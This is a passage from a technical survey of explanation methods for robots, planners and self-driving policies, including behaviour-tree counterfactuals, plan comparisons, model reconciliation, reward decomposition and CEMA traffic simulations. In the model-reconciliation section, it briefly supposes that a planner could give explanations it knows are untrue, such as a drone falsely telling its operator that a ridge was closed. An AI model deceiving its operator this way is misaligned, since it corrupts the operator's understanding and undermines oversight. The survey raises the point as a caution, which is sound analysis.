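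Love, Andriella and Alenyà (2025), in *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions*, answer questions of the form "why A and not B?" by giving each reason along with a change that would have led to B. In their example, a robot runs a memory exercise in which a person repeats a series of symbols. After a wrong answer, the robot ends the exercise instead of showing the symbols again. The explanation is that the person's frustration level was 0.8, and that the robot would have shown the symbols again at 0.7 or lower. A carer who thinks the robot ends the exercise too soon can then tell roughly what frustration level makes it stop.

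To find such pairs, the program builds a causal model of the tree, with variables for whether each part ran, what it returned and what it decided, and for facts about the world such as the frustration level. It then changes the variables that could have influenced A, one at a time, and recalculates the result. It keeps the changes that lead to B. If no single change does, it tries two together, then three, up to a set limit.

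A drone's behavior tree might be a fallback with two branches. The left branch is a sequence that checks whether the battery is below 30% and, if so, flies the drone to base. The right branch searches the next area. With the battery at 25%, the check succeeds and the drone starts flying to base. While it flies, the left branch returns "running", so the fallback never reaches the right branch. If an operator asks why the drone is not searching, the program tries a battery level of 30%. The check now fails, so the left branch fails and the drone searches. The answer is that the battery was at 25%, and that the drone would have continued searching at 30% or above.

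The program would also find a stranger answer: "It is not searching because its flight to base has not failed." This is correct according to the tree, because if the flight had failed, the left branch would have failed too and the drone would have searched, but few operators would want to hear it. Love and colleagues report that one question about a tree with only five parts produces eight possible explanations. Their method guarantees that each change would produce B in the model and that no smaller set of changes would, but it does not account for how likely a change is or whether anyone could make it happen.

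The number of combinations also grows quickly. With 50 variables and four alternative values for each, there are 200 single changes to try but 19,600 pairs. The method also assumes that each part of the tree always responds in the same way to the same inputs, and it relies on programmers to specify which facts each part uses and changes. If they forget to specify that wind drains the battery, its explanations will never include the wind.

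### Turning the foil into a constraint

Other systems have no tree of ready-made options. They use a *planner*, a program that searches for a series of actions leading from the current situation to a goal, usually the series that minimizes some measure such as time or distance. An alternative to the chosen plan may therefore not exist until someone asks for one.

Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, first studied what people ask about plans. They showed 15 people plans for three tasks and collected 168 questions, of which 157 were "why" questions. The most common type, with 75 examples, was why the plan included a particular action instead of leaving it out. Their method answers such questions in five steps:

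1. Turn the foil into a constraint, such as "the plan must not include this action".
2. Add the constraint to the planning problem.
3. Run the same planner on the new problem.
4. Check that the new plan is valid for the original problem.
5. Show the two plans side by side, with their differences and costs.

The main example is a warehouse where two robots, Tom and Jerry, move pallets. Tom arrives early at the shelf where a pallet is waiting, but the plan leaves that pallet for Jerry. A user asks why Tom does not load it. The program adds "Tom has loaded this pallet" to the conditions for finishing and runs the planner again. The new plan takes 23.502 minutes, about three and a half minutes longer than the original plan, which took 20.003.

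A planner can also satisfy a constraint by adding an action that serves no purpose. When Krarup and colleagues asked why Tom did not set up a certain shelf, the planner produced a 23.004-minute plan in which he set it up and then carried on much as before. We learn little from this comparison about whether the shelf could have been useful. They therefore devised a stricter constraint that requires the action to contribute to a goal, and the resulting plan took 29.003 minutes.

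To test the method's speed, they put 840 randomly generated questions to a planner. It failed to find a plan for 86 of them within the time limit, which was three minutes for most problems. For each problem, the median increase in planning time was less than four seconds. On the harder problems, many of the constrained plans were better than the originals. The planner had missed these better plans on its first attempt, so asking "why not?" can reveal a poor decision as well as justify a good one.

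They also asked 20 volunteers to use the system to understand the warehouse plan. The ten who saw the differences and costs highlighted were generally somewhat satisfied with the explanations, while the ten who saw only the two plans were neutral. Some users still wanted the system to state its reasons, which users have to work out themselves from a comparison of costs.

### Why the drone took the longer route

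This hypothetical example shows what a stated reason adds. A drone has to carry medicine to a clinic, and its battery is at 60%. It can fly through a valley in 14 minutes or over a ridge in 11, including four minutes of climbing. Level flight uses 2 percentage points of charge per minute, and climbing uses 6. The operating company requires the drone to land with at least 25% charge.

| Route | Flight time | Charge used | Charge on landing | Meets the 25% rule |
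|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valley | 14 minutes | 28 points | 32% | Yes |
| Ridge | 11 minutes | 38 points | 22% | No |

The planner chooses the valley, and the operator asks why it did not choose the ridge, which is three minutes quicker. The program adds the constraint "fly over the ridge" and plans again. If the reserve rule is an absolute requirement, the planner finds no plan to compare with the original. Krarup and colleagues do not try to explain such failures.

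A planner that penalizes rule violations instead of forbidding them can still produce the alternative. Merhout and Inclezan use this approach in a program that schedules hospital nurses. The penalty for understaffing a shift is five points plus one for each missing nurse, so the penalty for a shift two nurses short is seven. The program avoids penalties where it can, but it can still produce a schedule that breaks a rule and identify the rule. For the drone, the method produces the 11-minute plan and its penalty. The operator can then get a proper answer: "The ridge route would have saved three minutes, but the drone would have landed with 22% of its charge, below the required 25%."

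The operator can then ask why the drone did not charge first. If the charger adds one percentage point per minute, charging the missing three points takes three minutes, and the delivery again takes 14 minutes in total.

Whether this answer is faithful depends on how the planner reached its decision. It may never have considered the ridge, in which case the reserve rule justifies the route but did not cause the choice. Krarup and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations are about the planning problem and cannot directly answer questions about the planner's search. An engineer can check by removing the rule and running the planner again without mentioning the ridge. If the planner now chooses the ridge, the rule caused it to choose the valley before. If it still chooses the valley although it is supposed to minimise flight time, it has probably failed to find the shorter route.

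### Correcting the questioner's picture

People often question a plan because they misunderstand the task. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) therefore treat an explanation as a correction to the questioner's model, meaning their beliefs about the situation, the goals and the available actions.

They call the robot's model M^R and the human's model M^H. Let C(π, M) be the cost of plan π according to model M, and C*(M) the lowest cost of any plan in that model. The robot's plan π* is the best in its own model, so C(π*, M^R) = C*(M^R). It puzzles the human because a different plan looks better to her, so C(π*, M^H) > C*(M^H). A complete explanation changes her model into a new one, M′, in which π* is the best plan:

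C(π*, M′) = C*(M′)

Every change must agree with the robot's model. The program looks for the smallest set of changes that works.

In the drone example, the correct answer depends on what the operator already knows. Suppose she knows the 25% rule but thinks climbing uses no more power than level flight, so she expects the ridge route to use 22 points and leave 38%. The drone only has to tell her that climbing uses 6 points per minute. An operator who knows how much power climbing uses but doesn't know the rule needs to hear only the rule. Someone who knows neither needs to hear both, because with either fact alone the ridge route would still look better.

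The shortest correction to a person's understanding of a robot can explain its plan at first but fail when she learns more. Chakraborti and colleagues describe a Fetch robot, a wheeled machine with an arm, which must tuck in its arm and lower its body before moving so that it does not topple over. Tucking the arm also lowers the body. If a person who knows none of this wonders why the robot tucks its arm before driving off, "it must tuck its arm before moving" is enough to explain the plan. But if she later learns that the robot must also lower its body, the plan looks wrong again, because she sees no separate step for that. If she is instead given the longer explanation that moving requires a lowered body and that tucking the arm lowers it, nothing else she learns about the robot's model will make the plan look wrong.

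They tested the method by randomly deleting parts of the robot's model to create the human's. In two standard planning tasks with ten differences between the models, the shortest complete explanation contained one to three of those differences. In a logistics task with five differences, it contained four or five, so little could be left out. The search for one block-stacking problem took about 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten, although approximate methods can reduce the time.

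The tests assumed that the program knew exactly what the human believed and that the human, like the planner, could find the best plan. A real drone would have to estimate its operator's beliefs, and a wrong estimate could lead it to explain something the operator already knew. Krarup and colleagues' method avoids this problem because the user's questions determine which alternatives the planner tries. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) also reports that people may find one correction more helpful than another that works equally well in theory.

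A program that models its user's beliefs could also mislead her. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that if corrections did not have to agree with the robot's own model, the planner could give explanations it "knows are not true". For example, the drone might falsely tell its operator that the ridge was closed. If she believed it, the valley would become the best route in her model, so the explanation would seem plausible to her.

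### Where the beliefs come from

All these methods start from facts that the system holds, such as "the battery is at 25%" or "the drone is at the responder's location". Some come from simple sensors, but others may come from a neural network that interprets camera images. In Koeman and colleagues' system, a user can click back from an action to a plan and from the plan to a belief. If the belief came from the sensors, the last answer is that the agent perceived it.

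Suppose a drone hands its supplies to a hiker because its vision network mistook his orange jacket for a rescue uniform. The program explains that the drone was with the first responder, was holding the supplies and had not yet delivered them. This accurately describes how the drone decided, but its belief that it was with the first responder was false, and an investigator needs to know why the network made that mistake. A better answer would at least name the source of the belief: "The camera software classified this person as a first responder." The investigator would then know to examine the network, although the goal-plan tree contains nothing that explains the network's error.

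If a single network makes the whole decision, there is no tree to consult. Winikoff suggests building a graph of such a system's observed behaviour and ascribing beliefs and intentions to the system, as other researchers have done to answer simple "why?" questions. The goals in that graph would be the researchers' hypotheses, and they would need the same kind of testing as the claim that the school car slows for children.

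## Finding causes by simulating how traffic could have gone

A driving system without a readable tree of goals may still have a clear measure of success. Engineers usually define a *reward*, a number that goes up when the car makes progress and down when it brakes sharply or hits something. Most rewards combine several aims, so one way to explain a choice is to separate the aims and see which of them the choice served.

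### Splitting the value of an action into parts

In reinforcement learning, a policy learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Many of these policies estimate a *Q-value* for each available action. Q(s, a) is the total reward expected from taking action a in situation s and then following the policy, with later rewards counting for less. If the Q-value is −33 for changing lane and −39 for staying, the car changes lane, but a passenger can't tell from those two numbers why changing lane scored higher.

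Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, therefore train a separate Q-value for each type of reward c. The parts add up to the whole:

Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

To explain why the policy prefers action a₁ to action a₂, they subtract one set of parts from the other:

Δ_c = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂)

A positive Δ_c is a reason for a₁, and a negative one is a reason against it. With invented numbers, the lane change might look like this:

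| Part | Change lane | Stay | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | −20 | −29 | +9 |
| Fuel | −6 | −7 | +1 |
| Comfort | −4 | −1 | −3 |
| Collisions | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| Total | −33 | −39 | +6 |

Some rewards have ten or more parts, so Juozapaitis and colleagues shorten the list. They add up the disadvantages, here 3 + 1 = 4, and look for the smallest set of advantages that outweighs them. Time alone is enough, because 9 is more than 4, so they drop fuel. They then look for the fewest disadvantages that make every remaining advantage necessary. Without the time saved, the shortened list has no advantages, so any one disadvantage would outweigh it. They keep the largest, comfort. The answer becomes "Changing lane saves enough time to make up for the rougher ride."

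*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to cars on a simulated motorway. The cars earned rewards for changing lane, speeding up and driving in the right-most lane. One car, the "Good Citizen", earned 8 points for the right-most lane, 3 for a lane change and 1 for speeding up. A bar chart showed the expected amount of each reward for each of the car's five possible actions.

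Such a chart shows the numbers that determined the action, but those numbers can be wrong about the rewards the car will go on to receive. Septon and colleagues used a training method that values each part of the reward as if that part alone would choose all later actions. Juozapaitis and colleagues had already found that this can fail. Their agent in a grid game kept walking into a wall while it was directly below a treasure that would have ended the game. The value for gold was calculated as if the agent would fetch some gold later, and the value for treasure as if it would then collect the treasure, but the agent did neither. Juozapaitis and colleagues' training method instead updates every part using the action with the best total, and they proved that the parts then converge to the correct values when a table can hold a value for every situation. Septon and colleagues checked that their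 cars learned about as well as cars trained on a single total, but this does not establish that the bars were accurate.

When the parts are accurate, they can reveal faults that don't show in the total. Juozapaitis and colleagues examined a policy that had learned to land a simulated spacecraft. Close to the landing pad, the penalty for crashing hardly affected its choices, which depended mostly on small extra rewards for low speed and for being near the pad. The simulator provides these rewards to make learning easier.

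A reward is harder to split when its parts are not simply added together. *DriveZero* (2026) describes a driving policy whose training uses eight value channels. Six of them concern driving quality, and the reward multiplies those six scores so that a good score on one cannot make up for a bad score on another. If two scores of 0.5 produce 0.25, there is no single correct way to divide the loss between them. The developers divide it by a fixed rule and use the channels for training and diagnosis. They also leave traffic-light violations out of the reward and report them separately, so an explanation drawn from that reward could never give a red light as the reason for stopping.

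*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) also splits each part of the reward by when it arrives. A lane change might then appear as a small loss of comfort now and a time saving ten seconds later. But a passenger who hears that staying in lane would take longer will probably ask why, and the reward doesn't show what on the road would cause the delay.

### Rolling back and running the traffic again

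Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2024) answer both questions in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* with a method called CEMA. It requires a *forward model*, which simulates how a situation could develop from a given moment. They use the one from IGP2, a planning program for self-driving cars. IGP2 uses each nearby vehicle's past movement to infer where it is probably going, then tests manoeuvres for its own car against many possible futures of the other vehicles.

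CEMA explains an action in four steps:

1. Roll the recorded traffic back to a moment before the action.
2. Run the forward model from that moment K times, so that the traffic develops differently each time.
3. For each run, record every part of the car's reward, and set y = 1 if the car takes the action and y = 0 if it does not.
4. Compare the runs in which y = 1 with those in which y = 0.

For a teleological explanation, the comparison is a difference between two averages. For each part c of the reward,

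w_c = mean(r_c when y = 1) − mean(r_c when y = 0)

CEMA ranks the parts by the absolute value of w_c. The parts are time to the destination, collisions, forward and sideways acceleration, and whether the car reaches its goal. If time has the largest difference, and the car arrives sooner in the runs with the action, the explanation is that the car acted to save time.

To explain an action by its circumstances, CEMA describes every vehicle with yes-or-no features. These record whether the vehicle speeds up, slows down or keeps its speed, whether it is faster or slower than the car, whether it stops, and which manoeuvre it spends longest on. CEMA then trains a simple classifier, logistic regression, to predict from these features whether the car takes the action. It treats the features with the largest weights as the causes.

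CEMA starts its simulations at a different moment for each kind of explanation. For goals, it rolls back to just before the action, because the planner's reward depends only on what the car does from then on. For circumstances, it rolls back to the start of the car's previous action, so that the events leading up to the decision can also vary. It then splits each run at the moment of the action and fits a classifier to each part. Otherwise, a behaviour that made the action more likely at one time and less likely at another could appear to have no effect.

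### Why the car changed lane

In the paper's main example, the car is heading straight on at a junction when a faster vehicle cuts in front of it and begins to slow down. The car plans to move into the left lane, and a passenger who sees the plan on a screen asks why. CEMA answers that changing lanes will shorten the time to the goal. The passenger asks why it will, and CEMA says that the other vehicle will be slower than the car. When the passenger asks why that vehicle will be slower, CEMA answers that it will decelerate and turn right. Finally, the passenger asks what would have happened if the vehicle had not cut in, and CEMA answers that the car would have gone straight.

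The first answer comes from the difference in average rewards, which was notable for time to the goal. The next two come from the part of the runs after the decision, where slowing and turning right had large weights. In the part before the decision, the classifier also identified the other vehicle's higher initial speed and its move into the car's lane.

Gyevnar and colleagues also asked CEMA a question with a foil, "Why aren't you going straight?" CEMA compared the runs in which the car went straight with those in which it changed lane. It found causes consistent with its earlier answers and gave the explanation that going straight would take longer because the vehicle ahead was slowing down.

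A constructed example with ten runs shows how the ranking works. Suppose the vehicle ahead slows in six of them:

| Vehicle ahead | Car changes lane | Car stays | Rate of lane changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slows | 5 runs | 1 run | 0.83 |
| Does not slow | 1 run | 3 runs | 0.25 |

The car changes lane far more often when the vehicle ahead slows, so slowing ranks high as a cause. Suppose another vehicle, far behind, speeds up in half of the runs, and the car changes lane in about 60% of the runs whether or not that vehicle speeds up. Its speeding up then ranks near the bottom.

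Logistic regression works with odds instead of rates. The odds of a lane change are 5 to 1 when the vehicle ahead slows and 1 to 3 when it does not. Slowing therefore multiplies the odds by 15, so its weight is the natural logarithm of 15, about 2.7. With a single feature, the weight adds no information beyond the two rates. With many features, the classifier fits all the weights together, so a behaviour that makes no difference once the others are known should get a weight near zero.

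### How people choose among causes

The ranking is based on a psychological theory, the *counterfactual effect size model*. *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection* (Quillien and Lucas, 2023) proposes that people look for the cause of an event by imagining other ways the situation could have gone. They favour alternatives that are likely in general and close to what happened. They then pick the factor that correlates most strongly with the outcome across those alternatives.

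The theory is precise enough to calculate. Let Pr(V) be the ordinary probability of an event V. If V happened, people include it in their imagined alternatives with probability

s + (1 − s) × Pr(V)

and if it did not happen, with probability (1 − s) × Pr(V). The number s, between 0 and 1, measures how closely people stick to the facts, and 0.73 fitted the experiments best.

In one of the paper's examples, Alice wins a game by drawing a green ball from one box and a blue ball from another. The first box has one green ball in every ten, and the second has four blue balls in every ten. With s at 0.73, people imagine her drawing green in about 76% of the alternatives and blue in about 84%. Across those alternatives, winning correlates with drawing green at about 0.75 and with drawing blue at about 0.58. The model therefore predicts that people will call the green ball more of a cause, even though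 she needed both to win.

Quillien and Lucas report that the model predicted people's judgements better than its rivals in four new experiments. Results were less favourable in the more recent *Assessing alternative models of counterfactual reasoning* (2026), which compared models with people's judgements about a realistic situation where causes made their effects more likely but not certain. A new model did as well as the leading ones, but all had shortcomings.

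The theory also has a narrower purpose than CEMA. Quillien and Lucas restrict it to cases where people already know what caused what and only have to choose which cause to mention. CEMA applies a similar calculation to simulated traffic, partly to find out which behaviours were causes.

### Testing the method

Gyevnar and colleagues tested CEMA on four simulated scenarios, with 100 runs for each question. Besides the lane change, the scenarios were a right turn at a junction, a roundabout and a merge into a queue. In each one, the car uses another driver's behaviour to infer something it cannot observe. At the merge, for example, a vehicle in the queue stops and leaves a gap, which makes sense only if its driver is letting the car in. CEMA identified that stop as the main cause of the car's early merge and reported that the car would have slowed and given way if the vehicle had kept going.

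The causes CEMA identified agreed with expert explanations in all four scenarios. The experts were the designers of IGP2, two of whom also co-wrote the CEMA paper, so the comparison is not fully independent. Gyevnar and colleagues also showed CEMA's answers to members of the public, and released the explanations people wrote for comparison as a dataset called HEADD.

They then made the scenarios busier by widening the road in the lane-change scenario and increasing the number of vehicles to 20, which produced 180 features. Most had no influence on the car, and CEMA still ranked the same causes highest. This is encouraging, because with 180 features and only 100 runs, some irrelevant features could easily match the car's actions by chance.

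To find out how many runs CEMA needs, the analysis was repeated with samples of 5 to 100 runs, with 50 samples of each size. CEMA identified the causes correctly even from small samples, and the weights grew with sample size.

They also made the predictions about other vehicles worse by moving the probabilities closer together. If a prediction gives one of d possibilities the probability θ, they replaced it with

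(θ + α) / (1 + dα)

Suppose IGP2 gives three possible paths the probabilities 0.9, 0.1 and 0. With α at 0.1, the setting for the main tests, these become about 0.77, 0.15 and 0.08, so even the path with an original probability of 0 appears in some runs. With α at 31.6, the highest value tested, each path has a probability of about a third. The weights of the causes changed little with α.

This result is not very surprising, because a logistic regression weight depends much more on how the car responds when the vehicle ahead slows than on how often that vehicle slows. In the ten-run example, the vehicle could slow in three runs or in eight, and the rates of lane changes would still be about 0.83 and 0.25. CEMA differs in this way from the psychological theory, in which Alice's green ball stands out because it was unlikely.

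### Why not draw a causal graph?

An alternative is to write down in advance what affects what. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) does this for a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. Its graph has four actions and nine variables, such as the numbers of supply depots, barracks and army units. Arrows lead from each action through the variables it affects to the rewards. People decide the direction of the arrows, and the program learns the equations they represent while it trains.

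If a player asks why the program did not build barracks, the method traces the chain of effects from the action the program took and the chain from building barracks, then compares the values along the two. The program had one supply depot, and according to its equations, the best number to have before building barracks was three. The explanation is that the program built supply depots to have more of them, because its goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

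Madumal and colleagues argue that specifying the direction of causes by hand is fairly easy and that people can test their assumptions against data. This is reasonable for a game with fixed rules, but Gyevnar and colleagues give three reasons why hand-specified graphs suit traffic less well. A graph that includes every relevant state, action and reward is hard to build and hard for passengers to understand, it can grow too large to compute, and it may need frequent rebuilding because the influences change as vehicles move. In the lane-change example, the other vehicle affects the car's speed only after it has cut in, and stops affecting it once the car has changed lane.

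*A Human-Centric Method for Generating Causal Explanations in Natural Language* (Gyevnar, Tamborski and colleagues, 2022) describes the group's earlier system, XAVI, which automatically built a graph from the record of IGP2's search. The graph linked the other vehicles' goals to their paths, the paths to the manoeuvres that IGP2 tried, and the manoeuvres to the rewards. For a lane change very similar to CEMA's, XAVI also answered that going straight would probably have been slower because of the vehicle in front. XAVI's explanations draw directly on the calculations that produced the decision, which helps make them faithful, but it works only with IGP2. CEMA can use any suitable forward model, but it has to infer from simulated behaviour what XAVI could read from the search.

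### When the comparison misleads

CEMA has serious difficulty telling apart causes that occur together. Suppose that in the ten runs, the vehicle ahead turns right in exactly the six runs in which it slows. Turning and slowing then have the same rates, 0.83 and 0.25, and running more simulations of the same kind would not help to tell which one matters. The children and the road marking near schools posed a similar problem.

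A fuller version of the psychological theory avoids this problem by changing the suspected cause directly. In the supplementary information for their paper, Quillien and Lucas pair each imagined world with a twin in which they set the suspected cause C to a new random value and keep everything that does not depend on C the same. They then measure how much the effect E changes. The score is the average of ΔE/ΔC over all pairs, multiplied by σ_C/σ_E, the ratio of the two variables' standard deviations, which puts different causes on the same scale. For the lane change, the intervention would make the vehicle slow without turning. CEMA, by contrast, only compares the runs that its forward model produces.

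The formula for goals can mislead too. Gyevnar and colleagues liken it to the comparison of treated and untreated patients in a randomised trial. But in a trial, chance decides who gets the treatment, whereas the car changes lane mostly when traffic is slow. Suppose the ten runs take these times:

| Vehicle ahead | Car's action | Runs | Time to goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slows | Changes lane | 5 | 15 seconds |
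| Slows | Stays | 1 | 20 seconds |
| Does not slow | Changes lane | 1 | 12 seconds |
| Does not slow | Stays | 3 | 12 seconds |

Changing lane saves five seconds whenever the vehicle ahead slows, and never loses any time. But the runs with a lane change average 14.5 seconds and those without one average 14, so changing lane looks half a second slower. If an engineer instead forced the car to take each action in all ten runs, the averages would be 13.8 seconds for changing lane and 16.8 for staying, a saving of three seconds. When CEMA looks for goals, it reduces this problem by rolling back only to just before the action. By then, the vehicle ahead has already cut in, so the runs should resemble each other more, though they can still differ in ways that affect both the car's choice and its travel time.

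Much of what CEMA finds also depends on human input. Gyevnar and colleagues chose the features and translated each question by hand into a form that specified the vehicle, the action and the tense. They acknowledge that real questions are much vaguer, and point out that any method of this kind needs features that people can understand. The choice of features limits the causes CEMA can find. If the car that slows near schools were responding to a road marking, CEMA could not identify the marking as a cause using features that describe only vehicles.

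Finally, the answers depend on the forward model. The test with blurred probabilities changed how often each predicted path occurred, but it did not remove the correct path from the list. Simulations based on the predictions Uber's software made in Tempe would have contained few or no runs in which Herzberg walked into the car's lane, so an explanation drawn from them could hardly have included her crossing as a reason the car should have braked.

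### Letting a language model question the simulator

AXIS, a later system by some of the same researchers, replaces the passive comparison with interventions. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) notes that the probabilistic model CEMA requires can be hard to obtain. AXIS needs only a simulator in which it can override a vehicle's actions. A large language model receives a description of the scene and the user's question. It can then add or remove a vehicle, force one to make a manoeuvre, or ask what a vehicle was doing at a given time. After up to ten rounds, it writes an explanation.

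AXIS also explained a lane change like the one in CEMA's main example. Using the language model DeepSeek-R1, it found that the car stayed in its lane when the simulator prevented the other vehicle's manoeuvre, and also when the simulator removed that vehicle. This is better evidence of a cause than a correlation would be, but it does not show whether the car changed lanes because the other vehicle slowed or because it turned right.

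In tests on ten driving scenarios, all five language models gave explanations that were rated more correct with AXIS than without a simulator. The best result rose from 3.59 to 4.23 on a five-point scale. Predictions of the car's goal based on the explanations also improved for four models, but predictions of its next action got worse for three.

There are two reasons to be cautious about these gains. Another language model, Claude 3.5, gave all the ratings and made the predictions, and no people took part. Also, the result reported for AXIS on each question is its best explanation from any round, chosen partly by its correctness score, whereas the models without a simulator had only one attempt. Some of the improvement in correctness could therefore come from having more attempts.

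*MACIE* (2025) uses interventions to estimate how much each agent in a group contributed to a shared result. It replaces one agent's actions with a baseline sequence, simulates how the others would respond, and averages the outcome over many repetitions. The simulation runs on a structural causal model learned from data, so the method again depends on a causal graph, and errors in that model can distort the answer.

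None of these comparisons covers a mistake in what the car perceives. Gyevnar (2024), in *Building Trustworthy Human-Centric Autonomous Systems Via Explanations*, imagines a passenger asking what would have happened if the car had missed a vehicle in the next lane. The ideal system replies that it would stay in its lane if it were uncertain about its surroundings. CEMA's tests assumed that the car could observe the position and speed of everything around it. Checking such a reply would require changing what the car observed while keeping the traffic the same.

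## Changing what a learned policy observes

CEMA and AXIS change the traffic and record how the car responds. An engineer can also leave the traffic alone and change only the numbers or images that reach the policy. The engineer usually looks for the smallest change to the input that would have led to a different action. The bank gave the refused loan applicant an explanation of this kind.

### The search as an equation

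Wachter and colleagues write the search as an optimisation problem. They look for a changed input x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

- f is the trained model, whose weights stay fixed.
- x is the input that the model actually received.
- y′ is the output the questioner has in mind, which is the foil.
- (f(x′) − y′)² is the gap between the model's output for the changed input and the foil, squared.
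- d(x, x′) is the distance between the original input and the changed one.
- λ sets how heavily a wrong output counts compared with a large change. The search raises λ until the output is close enough to y′.

Training works the other way round, by holding the inputs fixed and adjusting the weights.

Suppose a policy brakes when the gap to the vehicle ahead, divided by the car's own speed, is under 2 seconds. At 15 m/s with a gap of 24 m, the result is 1.6 seconds, so the car brakes. It would not have braked with a gap of 30 m, or at 12 m/s, because either change alone raises the result to 2 seconds.

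Suppose the output is 1 for braking and 0 for not braking, so y′ is 0, and d is the change in metres plus the change in metres per second. Leaving the input alone gives an objective of λ, because the output is wrong by 1. Lowering the speed to 12 m/s gives an objective of 3. The search therefore changes nothing when λ is below 3 and returns 12 m/s when λ is above 3.

A neural network's score usually changes gradually with its input, so the search can follow the score's slope. Because the search may still settle on a poor answer, Wachter and colleagues start it from several random points and keep the best result. The other results can serve as alternative explanations.

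### Which change is the smallest?

The answer of 12 m/s depended on how we measured distance. The table compares the two changes under other measures, using invented figures for how much gaps and speeds vary in the recorded driving.

| Measure of change | Gap of 30 m | Speed of 12 m/s | Smaller change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metres and metres per second | 6 | 3 | Speed |
| Metres and kilometres per hour | 6 | 10.8 | Gap |
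| Divided by typical variation in city driving (8 m, 3 m/s) | 0.75 | 1 | Gap |
| Divided by typical variation in mixed driving (10 m, 8 m/s) | 0.6 | 0.375 | Speed |

The policy is the same in every row. Wachter and colleagues suggest the kind of measure in the last two rows as a sensible first choice. They divide each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of its recorded values from their median. This cancels the units, but it makes the answer depend on which recordings the engineer used.

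The answer also depends on whether the measure adds up the changes or their squares. With squares, in metres and metres per second, the smallest total comes from a gap of 25.2 m and a speed of 12.6 m/s, because two moderate changes give a smaller sum of squares than one large one. Adding the changes themselves tends to leave most features unchanged, which makes the explanation easier to put into words.

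Wachter and colleagues saw the same effects in a network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They asked what changes would have given an average prediction to one white student with a grade average of 3.1 and an exam score of 39. When they measured distance by unweighted squared differences, the answer was a grade average of 1.5 and almost the same exam score. With their preferred measure, the grade average stayed the same and the exam score dropped to 34. For another student, the unweighted measure produced a grade average of −1.6.

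For the two black students in the example, the search changed their race to white, which revealed that the network's predictions depended on race. The explanations for the white students came from the same network but never mentioned race. So when a counterfactual leaves a feature unchanged, that is not evidence that the feature was irrelevant. Likewise, "the car would not have braked with a gap of 30 m" does not mean that the car's speed played no part.

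No measure is correct for everyone. An operator who can lower the car's speed but cannot control other drivers has good reason to prefer the explanation about speed, even if the one about the gap involves a smaller change.

### Changing a camera image

Many driving networks receive images instead of two numbers. If the search can alter every pixel, it tends to find an *adversarial perturbation*, a change too faint for people to notice that still flips the output. Wachter and colleagues point out that this is mathematically a counterfactual but explains nothing to a person. They argue that x′ must be close to x and also come from a "possible world".

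Early work on driving scenes kept the altered images fairly realistic by searching through the settings of an image generator that can draw only such scenes. *STEEX* (Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues, 2022) first labels each region of the image as road, car, traffic light and so on. It then searches for changes to the appearance of these categories, keeping every outline in place. A user can limit the changes to one category, for example to find out how the traffic lights would have to look for the network to decide differently.

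Because the method keeps outlines fixed, it cannot show that a decision depended on how close the next car was. *OCTET* (Zemni, Chen and colleagues, 2022) removed this restriction by describing each scene as up to 40 "blobs", each with its own position, size, shape, angle and appearance. In one scene, the network did not decide to stop, although the car in front seemed to have its brake lights on. It would have decided to stop if that car had been closer and its lights clearer, or if another vehicle had shown brake lights. Zemni and colleagues called the second result unexpected and thought it worth investigating.

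They also tested whether such images help people. They trained a network to judge whether a car could turn right and deliberately gave it a flaw: cars on the left could also affect its answer. Two groups of 20 people studied images along with the network's decisions, and one group also saw a counterfactual for each image. Everyone then predicted the network's decisions on new images, without counterfactuals. The group that had seen counterfactuals earlier was right 70% of the time, and the other group 52.5%. When asked what they had understood about the network, 65% of the first group mentioned the left side, and nobody in the second group did.

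This is good evidence, because the flaw resembles the school car's reliance on a road marking, and most people who saw the counterfactuals noticed it without a hint. However, the score counted only answers containing the word "left", and a third of the group missed the flaw. The networks in both papers also predict which actions a single image permits, rather than driving a car.

More recent image generators can produce whole drives. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) lists several that their developers present as capable of counterfactuals, including a Waymo system that simulates a recorded drive along a different route. These systems mostly change the car's action and predict what it would then see, whereas STEEX and OCTET change what the network sees to find out when its decision would change. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action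 Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) uses counterfactual changes to test whether the reasons driving models write affect how they drive.

### Situations the car could have reached

A scene may be realistic even though the car could not have got into it. Suppose a lorry pulls out 24 m ahead of the car in the braking example. The counterfactual "if the car had been travelling at 12 m/s" keeps the gap at 24 m, but a car that had slowed down beforehand would also have been further back. If it had lost 1 m/s in each of the previous two seconds, it would have been travelling at 13 m/s when the lorry pulled out, with a gap of 26 m, or exactly 2 seconds at that speed. The search that treated speed and gap as independent therefore overstated how much slower the car needed to be.

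Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the usual definition of a counterfactual does not carry over to policies that act repeatedly, because each situation results from earlier situations and actions. In their example, an agent on a grid must pick up any key and open the lock of the same colour. If someone asks why it moved right, the best answer may be that it had already picked up the blue key, or that it was heading for the blue lock. Icy squares carry a small risk of a large penalty. The agent may cross them because it prefers speed to safety, and a search that changes only features of the current situation would not find that reason.

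Reinforcement learning has no natural equivalent of a training data set, because the agent learns by trial and error. Methods that need such a data set, for instance to work out how much each feature typically varies, therefore have to change.

RACCER, a later method from the same researchers, searches for counterfactuals by trying out sequences of actions in a simulator. It judges each candidate situation by three criteria:

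- **Reachability** is the number of actions between the original situation and the new one.
- **Fidelity** is how likely the policy would be to take those actions.
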